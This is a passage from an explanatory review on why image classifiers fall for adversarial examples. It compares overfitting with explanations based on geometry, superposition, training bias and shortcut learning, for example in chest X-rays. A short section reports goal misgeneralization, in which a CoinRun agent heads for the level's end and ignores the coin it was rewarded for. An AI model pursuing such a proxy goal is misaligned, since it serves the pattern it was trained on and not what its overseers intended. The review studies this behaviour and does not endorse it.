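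### How much each explanation covers

Crawford and colleagues tried to sort adversarial examples into those that manipulate features of the data and those that exploit a quirk of one network, which they call adversarial bugs. For each network they attacked, they trained four more with the same design but different random starts. They then compared these four networks' average output on the original and altered images. Their score divides this difference by the typical difference between unaltered images of the two classes. A score near 0 means the other networks hardly respond to the attack. A score of 1 means they respond as if the image had changed class.

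The table gives results for a ResNet50 on CIFAR-10, trained either in the ordinary way or with sharpness-aware minimisation, which looks for parameters where small changes to the parameters do not raise the loss much. "Bugs" are successful attacks with a score below 0.10.

| Largest change per pixel | Ordinary training: accuracy under attack | Ordinary training: bugs | Sharpness-aware: accuracy under attack | Sharpness-aware: bugs |
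|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 66.5% | 64.3% | 79.1% | 27.8% |
| 3/255 | 3.7% | 39.6% | 7.5% | 16.2% |
| 5/255 | 0.7% | 14.5% | 0.7% | 3.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.7% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 0.2% |

Most successful attacks on the ordinary network were bugs when the changes were smallest, but almost none were at 8/255, the limit in Nakkiran's experiment. Sharpness-aware training removed many of the bugs but hardly helped against larger changes. It left the average change needed to manipulate the features at 0.013 per pixel, while adversarial training raised it to 0.051.

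A separate test supports the distinction. Crawford and colleagues took images that fooled a network and applied the random flips, crops, rotations and colour shifts used in its training. The network still gave standard adversarial examples the same wrong label 95.1% of the time, but it classified examples made by Nakkiran's method correctly 85.7% of the time.

The shares in the table cover only the weaknesses that the standard attack finds. Nakkiran's attacks fooled a network on nearly every image at 8/255, so bugs are common at that size too. The standard attack mostly finds features because it follows the gradient. A network without non-robust features could still have many bugs.

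A bug is not necessarily a result of overfitting either, because it may come from the random starting parameters and be unrelated to noise in the data. Conversely, the five networks learned the same task from the same data set, so noise that all of them had fitted would count as a feature. Sanyal and colleagues found that human labelling errors hardly reduced robustness, which suggests that shared label noise is not a large part of the total.

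The share of adversarial examples that overfitting may explain depends on the size of the change to the image. On CIFAR-10, it may explain some of the attacks that succeed with changes of about 1/255, where bugs are most common. From 3/255 upwards, most successful standard attacks manipulate patterns that other networks also use, and the experiments with altered labels show that such patterns can predict the classes of new photographs. Neither cleaning the labels nor adding more data would remove these patterns, although more data can help a network learn to do without them. Schmidt and colleagues had found that a robust network needs more images, and Ilyas and colleagues point out that this is because it has to ignore part of the information in each one.

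## Explanations from geometry and internal representation

An attacker can make an ordinary image classifier assign almost any image to almost any class by changing the image slightly. Even random noise usually needs only a small change before the network confidently classifies it as a cat. Useful but fragile patterns in the data explain part of this vulnerability. Other explanations involve the shape of the region a network assigns to each class, the way it stores features, or the training procedure. Some of these compete with overfitting as an explanation, while others are compatible with it.

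### How much of image space counts as a cat

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, study the set of all images that a network confidently assigns to a class c:

{x in [0, 1]ᴰ : p(c | x) > 0.9}

Here D is the number of values in an image (3,072 for CIFAR-10), and p(c | x) is the probability the network gives to class c. Sampling from the set means starting with random noise and following the gradient that raises this probability until it passes 0.9.

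They then measure in how many directions the samples vary. If λ₁, …, λ_D are the variances of the samples along their principal axes, the participation ratio is

(λ₁ + … + λ_D)² / (λ₁² + … + λ_D²)

The participation ratio estimates the dimension of a set of samples by dividing the square of the summed variances by the sum of the squared variances. It equals D, the number of axes, when the samples vary equally along every axis, and 1 when they vary along only one. For variances of 10, 1 and 1, it is 144/102, or about 1.4. A second estimate of dimension uses the distances from each sample to its two nearest neighbours. When the true dimension is high, this estimate is only a lower bound.

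| Network | Values per image | Participation ratio: natural images | Participation ratio: network's set | Neighbour estimate: natural images | Neighbour estimate: network's set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard network, CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | about 10 | about 3,060 | about 20 | at least 500 |
| CLIP, small images of cats | 3,072 | 10 | 2,650 | 21 | at least 412 |
| CLIP, full-size images | 150,528 | about 20 | over 135,000 | about 45 | at least 3,450 |
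| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 150,528 | about 20 | over 130,000 | not measured | not measured |

The standard CIFAR-10 network classified 94.78% of ordinary test images correctly but had a robust accuracy of zero. CLIP learns to match images with captions, so its set contains the images whose match with a phrase such as "a photo of a cat" meets a threshold of 0.6. A string of meaningless letters gave a set of about the same dimension as a real phrase did. However, real photographs typically score about 0.3, so CLIP's set leaves out most ordinary pictures of cats.

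A simple model shows why such a set would make a network easy to fool. The model consists of a random point and a d-dimensional ellipsoid placed at random in the D-dimensional space of images. Each of the D − d dimensions that the ellipsoid lacks adds 1/6, on average, to the squared distance between them, because the ellipsoid does not extend in that direction. In a simulation with 3,072 dimensions, Salvatore and colleagues found a squared distance of about 500 for low-dimensional ellipsoids, close to the average of 512 between two random points, and about 50 for full-dimensional ones.

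In a test on 18 CIFAR-10 networks with different levels of robustness, those with higher robust accuracy had lower-dimensional sets that lay further from random noise. But even the most robust networks had sets with a participation ratio of about 250, roughly 25 times that of natural images. Most images sampled from the sets still looked like noise. Recognisable horses, dogs and deer appeared only for the classes with the lowest dimensions.

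This correlation does not establish that high dimension causes fragility. Adversarial training moves each class's region away from images of other classes, and a lower dimension could be a by-product. A short distance from the noise images to a network's set also produces a high participation ratio almost automatically, because the samples stay close to their starting points, which vary in all 3,072 directions. Another problem is that the fixed threshold of 0.9 excludes most ordinary images for robust networks but not for standard ones, since robust networks typically give only 60–70% confidence to test images that they classify correctly.

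The dimension account is compatible with overfitting but does not require it. A network could acquire such regions by fitting noise, by relying on fragile patterns, or because its training data contain no noise images labelled "not a cat". Salvatore and colleagues argue, however, that non-robust features are not the whole explanation, because robust networks shrink the entire region rather than only ignoring particular features.

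### Features that share dimensions

Another explanation concerns how a network stores features. A layer with n units can represent n features without overlap by giving each its own perpendicular direction. It can represent more if the directions overlap, which researchers call superposition, but the features then interfere with each other.

Suppose a layer has two dimensions and has to represent three features. It can use three arrows of length 1 at angles of 120 degrees, so that the dot product of any two is −1/2. If the features are active by amounts a₁, a₂ and a₃, the layer's activation is the sum of the arrows multiplied by these amounts. Reading off the first feature then gives

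a₁ − (a₂ + a₃)/2

When only the first feature is active, with a₁ = 1, the three readings are 1, −1/2 and −1/2. A unit that replaces negative values with zero recovers the right answer. But when all three features are equally active, the arrows cancel, and the layer is in the same state as when no feature is active. Superposition works on ordinary inputs because most features are absent from most of them.

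An adversary can create combinations of features that ordinary inputs rarely contain. Suppose 400 other features each overlap with a target feature by 0.1, and the adversary changes each of them by 0.02. Each change moves the target's reading by only 0.002, but together they move it by 0.8. The combined change has a length of 0.02 × √400 = 0.4, so a change of the same length to the target feature alone would move the reading only half as far. The sum works like Goodfellow and colleagues' sum over pixels, but with overlaps between features in place of weights.

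Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested this on a toy model that compresses 100 features into 20 units and then reconstructs them. They controlled superposition by varying how often each feature was present, since rare features interfere less and the model can fit more of them in. Across 30 models, those with more features per dimension were generally easier to attack, although vulnerability dipped where the models arranged features in opposite pairs. Adversarial training reduced the number of features per dimension, so in the toy model superposition and robustness affect each other.

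For ResNet18, Gorton and Lewis could test only whether adversarial training affects superposition, because nobody knows how to change the amount of superposition in a real network directly. They measured it indirectly with sparse autoencoders, models that learn to rebuild a layer's activations from a few features at a time. The autoencoders rebuilt the activations of adversarially trained networks more accurately, which suggests less superposition. Adversarial images also activated more features than ordinary ones (351 versus 126 in the last stage). Gorton and Lewis conclude that superposition is a major factor in adversarial examples, but acknowledge that they cannot measure how much it contributes.

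Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, first released in October 2025, predict the attacks themselves. In their artificial task, each input provides evidence for several classes, and the class with the most evidence is the label. The network passes the input through a bottleneck, a layer with few dimensions. To move an input from class a to class b, the most efficient change is

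δ ∝ Wᵀ(w_b − w_a)

where W maps the input into the bottleneck and w_a is the direction along which the network reads the evidence for class a. The evidence for an unrelated class therefore changes too, in proportion to how far that class's direction overlaps with w_b − w_a. Attacks found by the standard gradient method pointed almost exactly the predicted way, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 means the same direction. When the bottleneck had one dimension for every class, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples.

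The same model offers an explanation for why attacks transfer between networks. When the inputs were uncorrelated, networks with different random initializations arranged their features differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. Correlations between pairs of inputs raised this to 33%. With correlations across all inputs, the networks learned nearly the same arrangement, and 98% of attacks transferred.

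The evidence is weaker for photographs. Stevinson and colleagues tested how well the overlaps predicted changes in the scores of the uninvolved classes when CIFAR-10 classifiers were attacked. The correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.89 with a two-dimensional bottleneck, but those networks classified only 58.7% of ordinary images correctly. With ten dimensions for the ten classes, the correlation was 0.16. In networks without an added bottleneck, a stronger penalty on large weights raised it from 0.14 to 0.79, because the penalty made the activations vary in fewer directions. This fits poorly with the overfitting hypothesis, since the penalty is a standard remedy for overfitting. However, the correlation measures the pattern of an attack, not how easily attacks succeed. Stevinson and colleagues claim that superposition is sufficient for fragility, but not that it is necessary.

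### Why robust training might reduce superposition

*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) connects superposition with the non-robust features of Ilyas and colleagues. In this explanation, adversarial training makes a network stop using its non-robust features, so it has fewer features to fit into the same space.

Elimadi used Gorton and Lewis's toy model with 100 features, multiplying 30 by 6 to represent robust features and the other 70 by 0.2 to represent non-robust ones. At all four sparsity levels tested, the adversarially trained model dropped all 70 non-robust features and kept all 30 robust ones. The normally trained model kept all 100 features at two of those levels.

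The result depends on treating faint features as "non-robust". The model only reconstructs its input, so none of the features predicts a label, and the faint ones differ from the others only in size. Dropping a faint feature adds about 1/900 as much to the squared error as dropping a strong one. Elimadi also chose a range of sparsity in which adversarial training was already known to make the model drop more features. The experiment shows that the proposed chain of causes can occur, but no one has yet tested it on a real classifier.

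Superposition is an alternative to overfitting as an explanation of fragility because it can produce adversarial examples even when every label is correct, as in Stevinson and colleagues' task, where the labels follow exactly from the inputs. But overfitting can also involve superposition. Tom Henighan and colleagues at Anthropic found in 2023 that toy models trained on few examples store individual examples in superposition instead of general features. Interference could then come from memorised examples as well as from useful patterns.

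### Are real networks so tightly packed?

Huang and colleagues found in 2022 that deep, narrow networks were more robust than shallow, wide ones. This is an objection to the idea that superposition causes fragility, because narrow layers have to hold more information per unit and so should make a network easier to fool. The objection is not decisive, because a deep network can spread its features over more layers. If a deep network and a wide one have the same number of units and learn the same features, it is unclear which has more superposition.

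Another objection is to the idea of superposition itself. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argued that researchers had misread the original evidence. Cammarata works at Goodfire, the same company as Gorton and Lewis, and had helped to produce that evidence. It came from InceptionV1, an early image classifier in which single neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now attributes most such cases to related meanings that grow out of one another, and to faults in the network's design. In the language model Qwen3-32B, the essay estimates, about 90% of "neuron poles" have one main job. (A pole is either the positive or the negative side of a neuron's activity.)

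Other researchers were less convinced. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center replied that people understand less than 0.01% of the leading models' inner workings, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026). Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the overall picture.

In November, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) followed with a technical paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, which Lewis co-wrote. In one language model, they kept only the 320 most active of 4,096 neurons in each layer for each token (a word or part of a word), and the loss rose by just 2.9%. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) applied the same limit to 23 open models. The share of neurons needed fell as models got larger, for example from 37.9% to 21.5% in the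 Gemma 3 family. But the number needed per token rose, and was about twenty times as high in the largest Gemma 3 model as in the smallest.

This does not settle the question for adversarial examples, because a neuron can respond mainly to one thing and weakly to many others, and an attack works by adding up weak responses. Cammarata notes that the 90% figure depends on how much one counts weak activations. Some overlap is also unavoidable, since ResNet-18 reads 1,000 ImageNet classes from 512 dimensions, where 1,000 directions cannot all be perpendicular. The dispute weakens the claim that superposition is the main cause of adversarial examples more than the claim that interference contributes to them.

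### When gradient descent misses a robust solution

Gradient descent can produce a fragile network even when the network has the capacity to fit the same data robustly. Spencer Frei and colleagues proved this in 2023 for two-layer networks trained on data that form clusters, with the centres of the clusters nearly perpendicular to each other. The trained network classifies new examples well, even if it has many more parameters than training examples, but small changes to its inputs fool it.

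A simplified calculation shows how. Take k clusters whose centres μ₁, …, μ_k are perpendicular and have length √d, and give each a label yⱼ of +1 or −1. Suppose the network's output is the sum of the evidence from all the clusters:

f(x) = y₁(μ₁·x) + … + y_k(μ_k·x)

At the centre of a positive cluster, the output is d. An adversary can move the input in a direction that lowers every cluster's contribution to the output at once. A move of length r lowers the output by r√(kd), so the answer flips once r exceeds √(d/k). With k = 100 clusters, this threshold is 0.1√d. A classifier that chose the nearest centre would resist any move shorter than half the distance between two centres, or about 0.71√d.

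This explanation competes directly with overfitting. The network that gradient descent finds has low error on new data, so it has not overfitted in the strict sense. Its fragility comes from the bias of training towards a particular kind of solution. Sanyal and colleagues had suspected something similar when they argued that training tends to produce boundaries that are too simple. The proof covers only small networks and a special kind of data, so it doesn't show how much of the fragility of large image classifiers has this cause.

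### Changes that a network ignores

Classifiers can also fail in the opposite way, by giving the same answer when the true class has changed. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, call this excessive invariance. Let F(x) be a network's class scores and o(x) the class that a person would give. An invariance-based adversarial example is an altered input x* for which

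F(x*) = F(x) but o(x*) ≠ o(x)

Jacobsen and colleagues built a network that can run backwards. It turns an image into a list of as many numbers as the image contains, and uses only some of them as class scores. They combined the scores from one image with the unused numbers from another, then ran the network in reverse. The result looked like the second image but gave exactly the same probabilities for all 1,000 ImageNet classes as the first. The network's error on ordinary ImageNet images was 29.5%, similar to that of a ResNet18. A gradient search produced nearly the same effect in an ordinary ResNet152.

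Jacobsen and colleagues also trained a network to tell whether a point in 100 dimensions lay on a sphere of radius 1 or one of radius 10. The network reached 100% accuracy, yet they could move a point from the inner sphere to the outer one without changing the network's answer. They say that a lack of training data did not cause this failure.

"Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability" (Jacobsen et al., 2019) attributes networks' failure to use all the relevant features to the usual loss function, cross-entropy, which rewards a network for giving high probability to the right label. Once a few features predict the labels well, the network gains little by using the others. As a remedy, the paper trains a second classifier to predict the label from the outputs that are not class scores, and trains the main network to prevent this. It proves that this keeps all the information about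 the label in the class scores under certain changes to the data, provided that training fully succeeds and the other outputs do not become more informative about the label.

Excessive invariance is nearly the opposite of fitting accidental detail, because the network uses too little of the relevant information. But it cannot replace overfitting as an explanation of the panda example. The images altered to demonstrate excessive invariance look completely different to a person, while the critique's second premise concerns changes that people hardly notice.

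### The best classifiers and human observers

Image classifiers have become much more robust to adversarial examples but are still vulnerable. Schmidt and colleagues' adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network had a robust accuracy of 47% in 2018. A 2023 network tested by Salvatore and colleagues reaches 71.07% when each pixel may change by up to 8/255. Brian Bartoldson and colleagues reported about 74% in 2024, after training large networks on many artificially generated images. These figures are upper limits, because a stronger attack than the standard set might fool the networks more often. Salvatore and colleagues still described adversarial examples as unsolved in March 2026.

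Perfect robust accuracy may be the wrong target. Bartoldson and colleagues predicted from their results that robust accuracy would level off at about 90%. They then showed people images that had fooled their best network, and estimated that human accuracy would also level off near 90%. Some of the changes had damaged these tiny photographs so much that they no longer clearly showed the original class. The benchmark counts such images as failures even though they do not meet the definition of an adversarial example.

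Image changes designed to fool networks can also influence people while leaving the picture clear. In 2018, Gamaleldin Elsayed and colleagues altered photographs to fool several networks and showed them to people for less than a tenth of a second. People made more mistakes on these than on the originals. In 2023, Vijay Veerabadran and colleagues removed the time limit, showed people two altered copies of the same picture and asked, for example, which looked more like a cat. People chose the copy altered towards "cat" more often than chance, even when no pixel had changed by more than 2/255.

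Adversarial changes to an image affect people far less than they affect networks. They bias people's choices between two nearly identical pictures when people are forced to pick one, while an ordinary network will confidently name the wrong object. But the people in these experiments had never seen the networks' training labels, so noise in those labels cannot explain why their choices shifted in the same direction as the networks'. At least some of the changes must contain visual evidence for the target class that both people and networks can use.

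## Spurious correlations and why networks prefer them

The critique's third premise is that networks rely on accidental cues because they fit noise. In the standard example, a bird classifier relies on the water behind a duck. Whether that water counts as noise depends on the definition of a spurious correlation, which researchers base on either cause or stability.

### Two definitions of a spurious feature

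Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, use the definition by cause. A feature is spurious if it correlates with the label but is irrelevant to the true labelling function, the rule that determines the label. In their mathematical model, the spurious features add no information about the label once we know the core features:

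P(y | core, spurious) = P(y | core)

If an expert sorts birds by body shape, someone who knows the shape learns nothing more about the label from the water.

Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, use the definition by stability. They start from a set of settings, each with its own data distribution D, and look for the classifier h* whose error is lowest in its worst setting:

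h* = the h that minimises the largest L_D(h) over all settings D

The features that h* uses are core, and all others are spurious. The classifier h* does not use water, because one that did would fail at a lake where the ducks nest in woods.

The definitions disagree about cues that are irrelevant but stable. Doctors treat pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, with a chest tube. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) point out in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* that a network trained to detect collapsed lungs may learn to detect the tubes. The tube results from the diagnosis, so it is spurious by cause. But if hospitals everywhere use tubes, it is a stable predictor. The network could then score well at every hospital and still miss newly arrived patients, who have no tube yet and most need the diagnosis. If we add a setting with only untreated patients,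 the tube becomes spurious by stability too. The stability definition therefore depends on which settings we list, while the definition by cause requires knowing how the labels are produced.

### Shortcuts pass the usual test

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more challenging conditions. It classifies the features a rule may use by where the rule works.

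| Features the rule uses | Training data | New data from the same source | Data from a different source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uninformative | fails | fails | fails |
| Overfitting | works | fails | fails |
| Shortcut | works | works | fails |
| Intended | works | works | works |

They trained a small network to tell stars from moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left of the image, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new images with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes appeared elsewhere. Shape, location and the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller) all predicted the label in both the training set and the test set, so accuracy on either set could not show which one the network used.

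Relying on a shortcut creates no generalisation gap. If 95% of bird photographs have a background that matches the bird, a classifier that uses only the background gets about 5% wrong in both the training and test sets.

A chance pattern, by contrast, usually disappears with more data. If we randomly give 20 photographs one of two labels and check a million irrelevant yes-or-no properties, such as whether one pixel is brighter than another, each property has a chance of 1 in 2²⁰, or about one in a million, of matching all 20 labels. We should therefore expect about one match. A classifier that uses it scores 100% on the training set and about 50% on new photographs, which is overfitting in the strict sense. With 40 photographs, a match would be very unlikely, whereas the link between ducks and water would remain just as strong after a million more photographs from the same lake.

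### Texture and shape in photographs

Texture is a less clear-cut case. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, made 1,280 images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people gave the shape 95.9% of the time, but a ResNet-50, a convolutional neural network (CNN), trained on ImageNet gave it only 22.1% of the time.

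Texture does predict the class in ImageNet. A network limited to patches of 9 by 9 pixels included the right class in its top five predictions for 70.0% of held-out images, compared with 92.9% for an unrestricted ResNet-50. Geirhos and colleagues repainted every training image in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer predicted the class. A ResNet-50 trained on the repainted images classified by shape 81% of the time. *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) reports that adding colour distortion, noise and blur to the training images reduces the preference for texture, while random cropping increases it.

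In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025), Burgert, Stoll and colleagues dispute the original conclusion. In the mixed images, the texture also fills the background and includes parts of the outline of the object it came from, which favours texture answers. People answered by clicking on silhouettes, which may have favoured shape. Burgert and colleagues instead removed one cue at a time and measured how much of its accuracy a network kept. A ResNet-50 with basic training kept 80% after they smoothed away the texture, and 83% after they cut each image into a 3×3 grid and shuffled the pieces, which destroys the overall shape. With a 6×6 grid, which also breaks up small parts, it kept only 28%, compared with 76% for people. A modern training recipe raised the network's figure to 62%.

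They conclude that these networks rely mainly on local shape. Shuffling also creates edges that no real photograph contains, so some of the drop in performance may come from the images being unfamiliar. Both texture and local shape predict the class in new ImageNet photographs, so using them is not overfitting. Texture is also not clearly spurious in the causal sense, since an elephant's skin is part of what makes it look like an elephant.

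### Hospital markers in chest X-rays

Chest X-rays are a clearer case, because the cue has nothing to do with the disease. Zech and colleagues trained a network to detect pneumonia in images from Mount Sinai Hospital and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), then tested it on images from Indiana. About 34% of the Mount Sinai images were positive for pneumonia, compared with about 1% of the images from NIH and Indiana. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that the network scores a random patient with pneumonia higher than a random patient without it, so guessing gives 0.5.

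The AUC was 0.931 on new images from the two training hospitals and 0.815 in Indiana. On the combined images from the two training hospitals, a rule that ignored the image and ranked patients by their hospital's pneumonia rate reached 0.861. The network's AUC was 0.805 within Mount Sinai alone and 0.733 within NIH alone. Much of the 0.931 therefore came from telling the hospitals apart. A network trained to identify the hospital was right for more than 99.9% of images from these two. Technicians put a metal token in the corner of each image to mark left or right, and the tokens differ between hospitals, but most other regions of an image also revealed the hospital.

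Zech and colleagues then built five training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. The overall pneumonia rate was 5% in every set, and only the share of pneumonia cases from each hospital changed.

| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate, NIH | AUC, same two hospitals | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
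| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The better the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the higher the AUC at the training hospitals. The AUC in Indiana was highest when the training hospitals had equal pneumonia rates, but Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases, so its figures are uncertain by nearly 0.1 either way. All the figures come from images held out of training. Zech and colleagues used early stopping, but it did not prevent the failure, which they describe as distinct from overfitting.

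DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, studied a more extreme case. Researchers had trained COVID-19 detectors on positive images from one source and negative images from another, so any difference between the sources predicted the label perfectly. DeGrave and colleagues trained a network on such data, and it lost half its predictive performance on images from other hospitals. They call this loss a "generalization gap", but it is a gap between two sources. When they swapped the left-right markers in one pair of images, the predicted odds of COVID-19 for the negative patient rose about a millionfold.

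Simpler models, including a logistic regression on fixed image features, did no better at the new hospitals, contrary to what the overfitting hypothesis predicts. Some irrelevant cues, such as the patient's position, carried over to those hospitals, so even testing at a new hospital can overstate how much a network has learned about a disease. In 2025, *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* named shortcut learning as a major reason for the lack of clinically viable X-ray models a year into the pandemic, and noted that more data does not necessarily help.

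### The coin at the end of the level

Shortcuts also occur in reinforcement learning, in which a program called an agent tries actions and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues used CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts at the left of each level and is rewarded only for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent still skilfully dodged enemies and obstacles on its way to the end of the level, but it generally ignored the coin.

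The agent sometimes collects a coin by accident, because the coin lies in its path. *CoinRun* (2023) describes a later version of the experiment, in which the agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The small difference may only reflect the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

The CoinRun agent had trained on 100,000 different levels, too many for it to rely on memorised moves. Langosco and colleagues consider such variety a precondition for this kind of failure, because agents trained with too little variety tend to memorise sequences of moves and lose their skill when the level changes. An overfitted agent would therefore fail to reach the end of a new level, whereas the CoinRun agent reached it but missed the coin.

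Placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the failure. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that varying the coin's position within the last 20% of the level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere. In a maze, however, an agent trained to find cheese near the top right corner kept heading for that corner until training varied the cheese's position over quite a large region.

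In another maze, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then had it choose between a red line and a yellow gem. They report that it went to the gem 89% of the time. The training reward fitted "go to yellow" and "go to the line" equally well, so its preference for the gem came from the agent's inductive bias.

### Why a network uses the easier cue

*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) tests whether networks rely on the simplest feature even when better ones are available. The paper calls a feature simpler if a decision boundary based on it needs fewer straight pieces.

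1. They generated data with two classes and 50 coordinates. On one coordinate, a single cut separates the classes. On each of the other 49, the classes alternate in five bands, which takes four cuts. Any one coordinate is enough to predict every label.
2. They trained networks of several designs on these data.
3. They shuffled the simple coordinate's values among the examples, so that it no longer predicted the label. The AUC fell from 1.00 to 0.50. When they shuffled the 49 banded coordinates instead, it stayed at 1.00.
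4. They removed the simple coordinate and trained again. With the same number of examples, the networks now learned the bands and reached 100% accuracy.

The networks could learn the bands but ignored them whenever a simpler feature was available. The same happened with images made by placing a handwritten 0 above a photograph of a car, or a 1 above a truck. Four standard image networks relied entirely on the digit, although a network trained on the vehicles alone reached 95.4% accuracy. Shah and colleagues also proved that, in a small network with d inputs, gradient descent gives a simple coordinate weights about √d times as large as those it gives an equally predictive banded coordinate.

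They then made the simple coordinate unreliable, so that it could give at most 95% accuracy, while seven-band coordinates still predicted every label. The networks kept using the simple coordinate and scored 94–95% on new data, although they reached 100% without it. Simplicity bias had lowered their accuracy even on data from the training source. Their training accuracy was 98% or more, so they had apparently memorised most of the examples that the simple coordinate got wrong. The resulting gap of four to five points between training and test accuracy shows that a network can take a shortcut and overfit at the same time. Whether memorising such exceptions strengthens the shortcut is a separate question.

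Shah and colleagues suppose that spurious features in real data tend to be simple, but their experiments do not measure this. Which features count as simple also depends on the network's design. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network could not have used location to tell the stars from the moons.

### What gradient descent adds

Simplicity cannot be the whole explanation. Nagarajan and colleagues showed that even a linear classifier uses a spurious feature when the core feature is just as simple and more reliable. They divided handwritten digits into 0–4 and 5–9, in a form that a linear classifier can separate perfectly, and added an input feature that matched the label in most training examples. They reversed the match at test time. The stronger the match had been in training, the less accurate the classifier was.

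They trace this to two imbalances in the data, one of which is geometric. A classifier needs smaller weights to separate a few examples than to separate many, so it can keep its weights small by using the background for the typical examples and the core feature mainly for the exceptions.

The other is statistical and comes from limited training time. Suppose the core feature always equals the label, +1 or −1, and the background equals it in a share p of the examples. The classifier's score is w × core + v × background. With an exponential loss, the background's weight v stops growing when the typical examples and the exceptions push on it equally:

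p e^−(w + v) = (1 − p) e^−(w − v), which gives v = ½ ln(p/(1 − p))

For p = 0.95, v is about 1.47. The core weight w keeps growing, but only with the logarithm of training time, so reaching ten times v takes about 130,000 times as long as reaching twice v. Any practical training run stops while the background still affects the output. This classifier gets the exceptions right, but a background more extreme than any in the training data could change its answer.

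Aahlad Puli and colleagues argued in 2023 that networks prefer shortcuts because the usual loss function favours large margins, meaning that it pushes examples as far as possible from the decision boundary. A shortcut can enlarge the margin even when the core feature already determines every label. They found this effect in a linear model without overparameterisation, so it doesn't require spare capacity for storing noise. Also in 2023, Katherine Hermann and colleagues separated how well a feature predicts the label from how easily a network can extract it. Linear models showed little bias towards features that were easier to extract but less predictive, but adding a single nonlinear hidden layer produced that bias.

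### Do the two failures share a cause?

Shah and colleagues argue that simplicity bias also explains adversarial examples. A classifier that combined all 50 of their coordinates would resist changes of length up to roughly √50, or about 7, because an adversary would have to alter many coordinates at once. A network that uses only one coordinate can be fooled by a change of about 1. When they looked for a single change that would fool a network on most inputs, more than 99% of the change they found was to the simplest feature. Networks of different designs were vulnerable to nearly the same change, which would explain why attacks transfer between them. On this account, networks can rely on spurious correlations and be vulnerable to adversarial examples even when every label is correct.

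If vulnerability to adversarial examples and reliance on spurious features have the same cause, training that removes the first should also reduce the second. On Shah and colleagues' own data, adversarial training made networks somewhat harder to fool, but they still ignored every complex feature. Moayeri and colleagues found that, on photographs, adversarial training can increase reliance on spurious features.

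To see why in a simple case, suppose a linear model is trained on data in which a core feature and a spurious one both equal the label. If the model puts a weight of 1 on the core feature alone, an adversary who can move the input by a distance of ε can shift the output by ε. If it puts ½ on each feature, the weight vector has a length of √(¼ + ¼) ≈ 0.71, so the adversary can shift the output by only 0.71ε. Adversarial training therefore spreads weight onto the spurious feature.

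When the limit applies to each input separately, the shift is ε times the sum of the weights' sizes. That sum is 1 whether or not the weight is spread across inputs, so spreading it doesn't reduce the shift. The shift is smaller if the spurious feature varies on a larger scale. A feature three times as large needs a weight of only ⅓, which reduces the shift to ε/3.

Moayeri and colleagues tested 20 adversarially trained ImageNet networks, ten trained with a limit on the total length of the perturbation and ten with a limit on the change to each pixel. In one test, they pasted objects onto new backgrounds and measured how much accuracy fell when the background came from a random class instead of the object's own. The drop was larger than for ordinary networks in nine of the ten networks with the total-length limit and five of the ten with the per-pixel limit. One ResNet-50 lost 18.9% of its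 accuracy, compared with 9.7% for an ordinary one. A test with waterbirds and landbirds gave similar results.

The harm depends on what changes in the data. With blur and noise, which affect objects and backgrounds alike, the adversarially trained networks lost accuracy only in proportion to their lower ImageNet scores. They lost more on photographs of household objects in unusual places and positions.

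Moayeri and colleagues also added a spurious feature to CIFAR-10 by tinting most images from five classes slightly red and most from the other five slightly green. Networks trained with a stronger link between tint and class were more accurate under attack, as long as the test images kept the link.

These results are compatible with the finding of Ilyas and colleagues that networks use faint patterns that a small change can reverse. As Moayeri and colleagues acknowledge, the spurious features that protect a network may not be the ones that make it vulnerable. A lake in the background is a spurious feature, but a tiny change to the photograph can't turn the lake into a forest, so a network under attack can safely use it. Simplicity bias may contribute to both failures, but adversarial training can make a network less vulnerable to adversarial examples while making it rely more on spurious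 features.

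## Whether memorised exceptions make spurious correlations worse

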